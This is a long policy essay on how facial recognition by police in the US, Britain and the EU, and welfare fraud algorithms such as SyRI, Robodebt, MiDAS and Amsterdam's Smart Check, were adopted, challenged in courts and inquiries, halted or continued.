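The most detailed accounts come from the Minneapolis area, where ICE agents told at least seven American citizens in January 2026 that they were being recorded with facial recognition. One was Nicole Cleland, a volunteer who had been following an agent's car to observe his work. He walked up to her and addressed her by name. Three days later the government revoked her trusted-traveller privileges without explanation, according to The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that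 the scan led to the revocation. The Department of Homeland Security calls Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, a "lawful law enforcement tool".

Federal agents are also giving local police access to face matching. Officers whose departments have agreed to help enforce immigration law can use a similar app, and more than 1,000 agencies could eventually have it. A ban on use by city employees would presumably apply to an officer using a federal app, but a ban on buying software might not.

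The federal scans may have made some cities more cautious. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that Kirkpatrick's plan for a city-run system had stalled partly because people feared state or federal agencies would take control of it. The same worry came up repeatedly in Milwaukee.

### Milwaukee's voluntary moratorium

In April 2025 Milwaukee police told the city's Fire and Police Commission that they wanted facial recognition software from the company Biometrica. In exchange, Biometrica would receive 2.5 million booking photographs, which police and jails take of people after arrest. The people photographed would have had no say, and some may never have been convicted. The police also admitted that other forces had been running searches for them for two to three years.

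In May 2025, eleven members of Milwaukee's city council wrote to the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, to oppose facial recognition. The Equal Rights Commission also voted unanimously against it. Neither the letter nor the vote bound the police. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, by Morales and Gutierrez, explains that the Fire and Police Commission once set policy for the department, but a 2023 state law known as Act 12 took that power away.

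Milwaukee police kept poor records of their past use of facial recognition. After five months and a threat to sue, the ACLU of Wisconsin learned that the department did not track its requests for facial recognition. A search of the city's email for the term returned 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. The ACLU then asked about 16 cases that police had cited to show the technology's value, and found that several of the police reports did not mention facial recognition. The department later began a log, but it went back only to 2024, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*. The ACLU ultimately learned of 18 investigations in which Milwaukee police had used other forces' systems.

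More than 60 residents attended a five-hour commission meeting on February 5, 2026. Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether police were still using facial recognition, and Inspector Paul Lough said they were, "as needed". Bree Spencer, the commission's vice-chair, had not known that they were. The next day the department announced a moratorium on all use and dropped its plan to acquire the software. It said it still considered the technology useful but valued public trust more. The county sheriff later abandoned a separate agreement to explore Biometrica's software.

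Milwaukee is much better evidence than Cruise's suspension that public distrust can stop a technology. The police cited public concern as their reason for stopping, and no new accident or wrongful arrest in the city had forced them to. The commission could no longer order a halt, but it could still ask questions in public, and by doing so it revealed that the technology was still in use.

The chief issued the halt as a directive, which binds individual officers, but he or a successor could withdraw it without a vote. It is due to last until the department finishes a formal policy. The police promised to consult the commission, the council and the mayor, but did not promise to accept an objection. Norman has suggested that the technology will almost inevitably return, and the police union wants it back. Both agencies said that spring that nothing had changed since February. An ordinance would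 offer more lasting protection, but Austin's experience shows that the city would still need to check that officers obeyed it.

### Virginia, and how many bans survive

Virginia reversed its ban even faster than New Orleans did. Dave (2022) reported in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* that the state was due to end its prohibition on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it. Dave attributes the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and more lobbying by the software's developers. But in 2025 Virginia was still one of four states, along with Maryland, Montana and Vermont, that explicitly barred their police from live facial recognition. Virginia and New Orleans therefore ended up with similar rules on paper, allowing some searches of stored images but no live scanning.

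There is no reliable count of the local bans that councils have adopted, repealed and kept. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, told MacMillan that 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, had voted to prohibit police use by May 2024. A year later it told the Post that at least 19 cities outside the four states barred live use. A city can forbid live scanning and still allow searches of stored images, so the lower figure does not show that two cities dropped their bans. The first figure may also overstate the number of bans in force, since a count of places that "voted to prohibit" the technology could include New Orleans.

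## Facial recognition in Britain and the EU: practice first, law later

Nobody voted on police facial recognition in England and Wales, whereas American councils did, although officers in some places later got round the result. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live scanning at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The government set out its plans for a specific law only in November 2026. The EU, by contrast, banned most live use by police before it had become common there.

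### General powers and the Bridges case

British police don't need separate permission to use a new technology if their existing powers cover it. The common law, which judges have built up through their decisions, allows police to obtain and store information for policing purposes. South Wales Police relied on that power when it used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between 2017 and 2019. It scanned around 500,000 faces and compared them with watchlists that usually held 400 to 800 people.

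Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed the cameras twice in Cardiff, once on a busy shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He sued and lost in 2019, but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges found that:

- The police had interfered with his right to a private life without a sufficient legal basis, because no clear rule limited whom they could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras.
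- Their data protection assessment was deficient, because it assumed that the scanning did not infringe that right.
- They had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

The judges did not find live facial recognition unlawful in itself. By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that the police had the power to use it. The court also held that the two scans were proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. It issued a declaration of what the police had done wrong, and South Wales Police did not appeal.

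The Court of Appeal added that a police force's own published policy could count as "law" for this purpose. The police could therefore fix the main fault by writing a more precise policy, without legislators' approval.

### The Met's revised policy

The Met adopted such a policy in September 2024. It allows live scanning in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be in a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate.

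Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in the High Court in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The cameras had mistaken Thompson, a Black community volunteer, for his brother near London Bridge in February 2024, and officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. On April 21, 2026, the judges dismissed the claim because the policy limited officers' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

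The ruling is narrow. The claimants did not dispute the police's power to use the technology, argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under equality law. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. They also considered only the revised policy, which the Met adopted more than six months after officers stopped Thompson.

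The claimants plan to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*. But the legal test concerns how clear the rules are, and the police can pass it with rules they wrote themselves that allow a great deal of scanning. *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* reports that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment and urged Parliament to "enable, rather than over-regulate" such technologies.

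### How far police use has spread

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force scanned more than three million faces, at least six times as many as South Wales Police had scanned in two years.

Watchlists have grown too. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records watchlists of 8,684 to 9,361 people for deployments in December 2025 and January 2026. In five of those deployments, the software produced 42 alerts and officers made 14 arrests. The force recorded none of the alerts as false.

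From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met also ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and similar structures instead of on vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met then planned permanent cameras for Oxford Street, one of London's main shopping streets, from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

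| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 4 |
| Greater Manchester, five deployments | 85,831 | 14 | About 2 |
| Rail police trial in London | Over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The rail police spent £320,000 and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

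Officials have also found new uses for face matching. In autumn 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, published documents describing live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, a campaign group, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

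In November about 100 Met officers were testing a phone app that compares a photograph of someone in the street with about a million custody pictures. Officers must explain why they are taking the photograph but do not need the person's permission, according to *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software.

### Has it reduced crime?

The arrests are the best evidence of benefit. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, and more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people it has arrested through live facial recognition have since received a charge or caution. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Officers would have had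 little hope of picking those people out of the crowd without the software. Police would have caught some of the other people arrested anyway, but the totals don't show how many.

The evidence that the cameras reduced crime is much weaker. Crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. If the 35 minutes counts only time when the cameras were running, they ran for about 100 hours to produce 173 arrests, or little more than 2% of the six months. Arresting wanted people could still have prevented some crimes, but the comparison with the previous year can't separate that effect from extra police patrols or a wider fall in crime. A better test would compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

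### Who gets wrongly flagged?

The Met reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, or 0.0003% of faces scanned. Eight of the ten involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether the Met is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 1% of the time, rising to about 5% if the share was half. So the imbalance is hard to put down to chance unless the cameras were mostly in places where about half or more of the passers-by were Black.

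Even so, the cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. A false alert happens when the software mistakes a passer-by for someone on the list, so a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software handles all faces equally well.

Controlled tests can separate these explanations because the testers know who everyone is. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the Met's live software on about 400 volunteers. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist, and differences in false alerts between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At lower thresholds, it produced significantly more false alerts for Black people than for others. A force could therefore make its system discriminatory by lowering the threshold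 to catch more suspects, and the Court of Appeal noted in Bridges that most systems let the user choose the threshold.

The false alert rate also depended on the size of the watchlist. At the same 0.6 threshold, it was about one in 60,000 people with 1,000 names on the list and one in 6,000 with 10,000. Lists like Manchester's therefore need stricter settings to keep false alerts as rare as with shorter ones.

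The laboratory found much larger differences in the software that police used for retrospective searches of the national database. At a low threshold, the software returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to results the Home Office released in December 2025. The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which it calls highly accurate and free of bias, and forces can adopt it from 2027. The test results will be a good guide to its performance only if forces use similar thresholds and images.

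### A consultation about terms of use

The government opened a ten-week public consultation on December 4, 2025. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), it asked which technologies a new law should cover, who should be able to use them and when, and what safeguards should apply.

Some respondents still argued for a halt. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asked the Home Office at least to stop its rollout until better data protection was in place. But the government had in effect already decided that police use would continue. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* said the consultation would lead to laws "to enable" the use of facial recognition, and listed "fast, wide and safe" adoption of AI among its aims. The public could influence the conditions of use but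 had little chance of ending it, so the consultation is weak evidence that the public now consents.

The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks. It published one on November 4, 2026, 38 weeks after the consultation closed. In the meantime, the Met had announced its West End expansion. Liberty, the civil liberties group that had supported Bridges, argued that safeguards should have existed before the cameras reached town centres.

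In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government reported public support for a specific law and promised one. A single independent body would replace the existing overseers and could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules. This would strengthen oversight, because the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no enforcement powers at the time of *Bridges*. The government also promised independent bias testing and separate codes of practice for the police and businesses.

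One proposed limit would allow police to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This may restrict police very little, because with 9,000 people on a watchlist, officers could believe that of almost any city centre. In Bridges, the judges had given a stricter example of a suitable rule, under which police would need reasonable grounds to think that people on the list *will* be present.

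William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but sees large gaps in it. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, who would judge whether a use was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament when he wrote on November 17. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only England and Wales.

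### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, starts from a prohibition. Since February 2, 2025, police in member states may not use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular missing people, or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
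- to find a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police cannot rely on these exceptions until their own country passes a law allowing them, and a country may allow only some of the three, or none. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

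It is unclear how many member states have passed such laws, and a law would not by itself show that police had used an exception. The most public dispute so far has been in Hungary, where parliament in 2025 banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is well outside the three permitted purposes, but the prohibition covers only live recognition, so the legal argument depended partly on how quickly Hungarian police could get a match. The Act counts recognition with "limited short delays" as live, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

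The ban does not cover searches of older footage. These come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. In October 2026, Crow's Nest noted that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

British campaigners disagree about whether to copy the Act. In its response to the consultation, Liberty recommended a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch called the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable in a myriad of situations".

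### What happens when legislators do nothing

Police in an EU member state cannot lawfully use live facial recognition in public unless its parliament passes a law allowing it. Britain's Parliament passed no specific law on the technology for a decade, and police use grew from a trial at one carnival to millions of scans a year. What the law allowed by default mattered in much the same way for robotaxis in New York and California.

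Police could keep using the cameras even if Parliament rejected the Police Reform Bill, because they would still have their common-law powers and the Met would still have the policy that the High Court upheld. Opponents would need a majority in Parliament to ban live scanning, whereas in an EU country its supporters need a majority to allow it.

The Croydon pilot would probably be illegal under the EU's ban, because police were scanning a shopping area for a long list of people wanted for many different offences. A country that keeps the ban misses arrests like those in Croydon, where police caught suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also learns less about how well the technology works on its own streets.

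A legislature could get that evidence without leaving the decision to the police. It could authorise a fixed-term trial, choose comparison areas in advance and require the scanning to end unless legislators voted to continue it. The Met's Croydon pilot had an end date, but the Met itself judged the results and decided to expand.

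## Welfare algorithms: stopped by courts and inquiries, then often replaced

Benefit claimants can't avoid a risk score, and may not know they have one, whereas shoppers who dislike the police cameras planned for Oxford Street can go elsewhere. Claimants also carry little weight at elections. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, according to the Pulitzer Center, which is less than 4% of the city's population. This helps explain why governments could run such systems for years, and why courts, auditors and journalists have done more than voters to stop them.

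### SyRI and its secret risk model

Dutch agencies began linking their records to find fraud long before a law specifically covered the practice. In a 2005 project, officials compared water companies' data on water use with the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Dutch couples can claim more if they live apart, and very low water use may mean that nobody lives at an address.

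SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), grew out of this work. From January 2014 it had its own statute, which police facial recognition in Britain still lacks. But the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned that the proposal hardly limited the personal data officials could collect. The government largely ignored them and parliament passed the law without debate, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Some members of parliament later regretted this.

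The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a SyRI project worked. Public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to apply SyRI. A foundation, the Information Bureau, replaced names with codes and linked the files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that did not qualify. The software gave each person points for risk indicators, such as having several garages and vehicles, with more points for rarer indicators. If the total passed a threshold, the bureau restored the person's name and sent the case to an inspectorate. Its staff reviewed it and could issue a "risk report", which stayed on a register for up to two years.

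The government kept the indicators and the scoring secret, even from parliament, because it feared fraudsters would learn to avoid them. Officials had to announce each project in the government gazette, but they had no duty to tell people about a risk report. People could ask what the register held about them, but they first had to suspect they were in it.

A coalition that included privacy groups and a large trade union sued. On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI provisions violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but objected mainly that nobody outside the government could check whether the scoring was sound. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that the system connected fraud with poverty or an immigrant background.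 They did not find that it had actually discriminated, and they could hardly have established this without seeing the model.

The court ruled in claimants' favor, but it also refused to hear one of the parties, the National Client Participation Council, which represents benefit claimants under Dutch law.

The ruling was narrow. It left in force a general provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and the judges would not order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court might approve a similar system if the government explained it better. The government did not appeal, but it gave up little, since it had launched only five SyRI projects under the new law. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Rotterdam's mayor had already ended one of them because "it went too far", and that it was unclear whether the other four had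 found any fraud.

### The childcare benefits scandal

A much larger Dutch scandal came to light at about the same time. The tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and in 2013 it adopted an automated system to look for fraud. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that the system associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities and counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded repayments, often of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing from their files.

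Estimates of how many parents the authority wrongly accused range from more than 20,000 to nearly 35,000. Some parents went bankrupt. More than 1,600 children from the affected families went into foster care, though the accusations may not have caused every placement.

The algorithm was only part of the problem. It helped choose whom to investigate, but officials applying the law decided what happened next. The authority read the law so strictly at the time that a family could lose its whole allowance over a small paperwork mistake. An unbiased model would have spread this harsh treatment more evenly across the population without making it any milder.

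Gilman writes that officials hid information about the system and misled parliament. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. It offered victims payments of €30,000, which were slow to arrive. Few algorithms have had such political consequences, but voters soon returned much of the same government to office.

### What continued after the SyRI ruling

After the scandal, reporters asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city did so only in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood, where it worked with the national tax, benefit and employment agencies. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes similar projects in dozens of other poor neighbourhoods. The risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, and officials also analysed water and electricity use. Some project plans mentioned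 a risk model that turned out to be the one from the childcare scandal.

A mother of three in the city of Zaandam said inspectors had searched the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

The groups that had won the SyRI case said the government was still using a slightly adapted version of the system. But in an internal memo, the social affairs ministry called the link the press had made to SyRI unjustified (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2023).

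The history in the court's judgment partly supports both sides. The national steering group behind the projects ran 160 investigations between 2008 and 2014, only 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors. Officials could therefore continue neighbourhood investigations without SyRI, especially since the judges had left the data-sharing provision in place. The ministry had a point about the legal instrument, but officials were still combining residents' records without their knowledge, which was what the lawsuit had been about.

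Some local officials knew their legal position was weak. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*, data protection officers had been raising the alarm for years, and internal documents from the city of Venlo called ignoring privacy laws a "political decision".

Ministers van Gennip and Schouten announced reviews in January 2023, and the government later halted the neighbourhood projects. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the participating agencies no longer gave the approach enough support. They now run projects on particular themes instead.

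A new data-sharing law, which critics nicknamed the "Big Brother law", took effect in March 2025. Its opponents included the trade union and the claimants' council from the SyRI case, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable. The law is only a partial successor to SyRI. Benefit fraud is not among its stated aims, and it covers only four existing partnerships, which deal with care, organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). Unlike the SyRI law, it requires officials to notify people when exchanging their data.

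Dutch agencies are increasingly using risk profiles, according to *Principes voor profilering*, a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission set up partly because of the childcare scandal. In May 2026 the commission recommended a temporary halt to their use until better safeguards exist. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) quotes its finding that citizens "often do not know that they are being profiled". The Hague judges had made much the same complaint six years earlier.

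### Robodebt: how an average becomes a debt

Australia's best-known failure, a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, relied on simple division rather than machine learning. The government ran it from 2015 to 2019.

Australia calculates unemployment benefit each fortnight from the claimant's earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office's income records covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the two and asked people to explain any mismatch. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the software spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated their benefit.

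Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and earns nothing. She correctly receives

13 × 550 = A$7,150.

Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, so the software assumes that she earned

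26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that assumption, her benefit in each of those fortnights should have been lower by

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.

The software therefore gives her a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, though she reported everything honestly and owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Many benefit claimants don't, because their work is casual or seasonal, or because they claimed only between jobs.

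Michigan had already made the same mistake with MiDAS, an automated system introduced for unemployment insurance in 2013, which estimated weekly income from quarterly earnings. Someone who truthfully reported a week without work could therefore appear to be lying. Gilman explains that the system then posted questions to the person's online account, which many former claimants no longer checked, and treated failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Over about two years, Michigan accused more than 40,000 people of fraud and demanded up to four times the original benefits. Auditors reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings and judged 93% to be wrong.

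### How Robodebt ended

Robodebt was far larger. When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

From 2017, some members of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit disputes ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, so no higher court had to rule on the method, and it kept using averages against everyone else. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's test case that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone that month.

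The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing of it. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017.

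### Australia's next unlawful system

After Robodebt, new laws required agencies to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cutting off payments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that enforces duties such as attending meetings and applying for jobs, did not follow these laws. The Ombudsman found that the government had used it to cancel 964 people's payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Garbutt-Young's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. The Royal Commission was hearing evidence about Robodebt during part of that period. Many of the people affected had to find old documents to get their money back.

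The government has kept the system paused since 2025 and took it offline in 2026 for several months of repairs. Simon Duggan, the head of the employment department, told senators that returning the system to "lawful administration" would require changes to the software, the procedures and staff training. Claimants must meet the same obligations in the meantime.

The 964 cancellations affected far fewer people than Robodebt, and this time the Ombudsman established what had gone wrong. But it is discouraging that, after Parliament changed the rules, officials kept using software that did not apply the new ones.

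### Sweden and Britain: models that ran for years

By 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had begun using machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefit for looking after a sick child. An official inspectorate warned in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency kept it. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis in which the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency has since suspended the model.

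Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has not suspended its model for flagging possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. Soon after the department moved these requests online, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected frauds in a year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Since 2021 the machine-learning model has scored the requests, and an employee reviews the riskiest and decides whether to pay.

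*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the first public figures on the model's results. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests for Universal Credit advances that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. The department estimates that annual fraud in advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to at most £60 million in 2024–25, but it credits most of the improvement to other controls. It has not disclosed what the model cost.

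The department's own analysis also found signs of bias. The model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over than younger ones, but staff were less likely to find those flags correct.

The result for foreign nationals is harder to interpret. The model flagged them more often than British citizens, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. For example, if the model flagged 200 of 10,000 foreign nationals and 100 of 10,000 British citizens, and staff rejected half of those flagged in each group, a flag would be equally reliable for both. But 100 honest foreign nationals would be reviewed, compared with 50 honest British citizens. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The equal rejection rates also depend on the staff's judgement, which may be influenced by knowing that the software flagged someone.

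The department has promised to retrain the model. It says the model is "three times better at identifying fraud risk", but that claim means little unless we know what it was compared with. The department also lacks much of the data it would need to test for bias by race or disability. Amnesty International has argued that the department may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination".

Outsiders have struggled to learn even this much. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) analysed 51 freedom of information requests about the department's anti-fraud systems, of which the department answered seven in full and 24 in part. Four requesters obtained documents only after complaining to the Information Commissioner, and the department did not give those documents to others who had asked for the same information. The researchers identified at least five risk-scoring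 models, four of them still on trial at the time of the requests. When the department finally published an official transparency record for the advances model, it blacked out details in 17 fields.

Claimants do have some influence, however. The department used to suspend payments automatically when its system flagged a claim as suspicious, but it had dropped that policy by January 2024. The official Neil Couling told MPs that it did so after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The change removed one of the harshest consequences of a flag but left the scoring in place.

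### Amsterdam: consulting claimants before the launch

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check. The city's earlier, cruder scorecard counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. For Smart Check it chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes, and consulted claimants before scoring real applications.

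The claimants' representatives on the Participation Council objected to the risk of bias, but they also considered the algorithm disproportionate, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A low fraud rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. Among 1,600 applications, roughly the number in the later pilot, 3% would be 48. A model that caught 80% of those but also wrongly flagged 10% of the honest applicants would flag about 38 fraudulent applications and 155 honest ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so its real record may not have been that bad.

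The city defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. The British model would probably fail this test because it sends more honest foreign nationals than honest British citizens to review. Smart Check's first version did fail it. In May 2022 it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women.

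The developers tried to correct this by giving less weight in training to past cases where non-Western applicants had made serious errors, and more weight to those where Western applicants had. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Neither result held up in the pilot. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the old files. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of this size produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. The Pulitzer Center investigation also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

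Project manager Paul de Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. The city official in charge ended the project instead.

The city's advance consultation did not give claimants a veto, but its other precautions worked fairly well. Caseworkers reviewed every application as the model did, so the city could compare their results, and the pilot ended after about eight months.

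### How long each system lasted

| System | Time in use | What stopped it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 6 years from its statute to the ruling; precursors from at least 2008 | A court, after civil society groups sued | Neighbourhood projects, then projects on themes |
| Dutch childcare benefits system | About 6 years before the scandal broke in 2019 | Public exposure and a parliamentary inquiry | Compensation; the same risk model appeared in plans for neighbourhood projects |
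| Robodebt | About 4 years | A test case in the Federal Court | Refunds, and debts that needed better evidence |
| Michigan's MiDAS | About 2 years of fully automated findings | Federal pressure, a class action and press coverage | A 2017 law requiring human involvement |
| Australia's compliance system | About 3 years from the first unlawful cancellations to the pause | The government; the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful | Repairs to the same system |
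| Sweden's sick-child benefit model | More than 10 years | The agency, after journalists' analysis | Unclear |
| Universal Credit advances model | 5 years so far | Nothing yet | Planned retraining |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | About 8 months | The city, after a failed pilot | Caseworkers |

These cases fit the hypothesis of weakened oversight much better than the hypothesis of a sudden ban. Some of the halts were abrupt, but most came years after an official body had objected. Dutch advisers warned about SyRI before it became law, Australian tribunal members rejected averaging when the government was still two years from giving it up, and Swedish inspectors waited six years for a halt. These bodies had enough information to object but no power to stop the system for everyone.

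The table probably makes welfare algorithms look worse than they are on average, because reporters and lawyers look for failures. It may also leave out harmful systems that nobody has discovered. Britain's advances model may have lasted partly because it does less damage than Robodebt. A wrong flag can delay or deny an advance to someone who badly needs it, but it doesn't create a debt of thousands of pounds.

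### The governments' case

Governments have good reasons to look for fraud. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state estimated welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the figure. American auditors estimated that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of all such payments. Stolen money can't go to people in need, and large frauds can turn taxpayers against the whole benefit.

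Such totals show that fraud is expensive, but not that a particular algorithm reduces it. Britain's model directly prevented less than £2 million a year. The Australian government lost money on Robodebt's averaged debts because it had to refund what it collected and pay compensation. The type of fraud also matters. Gilman attributes most of the American pandemic losses to organised criminals who used stolen identities. Better identity checks are a more obvious remedy for that than scoring real claimants on their assets or family circumstances.

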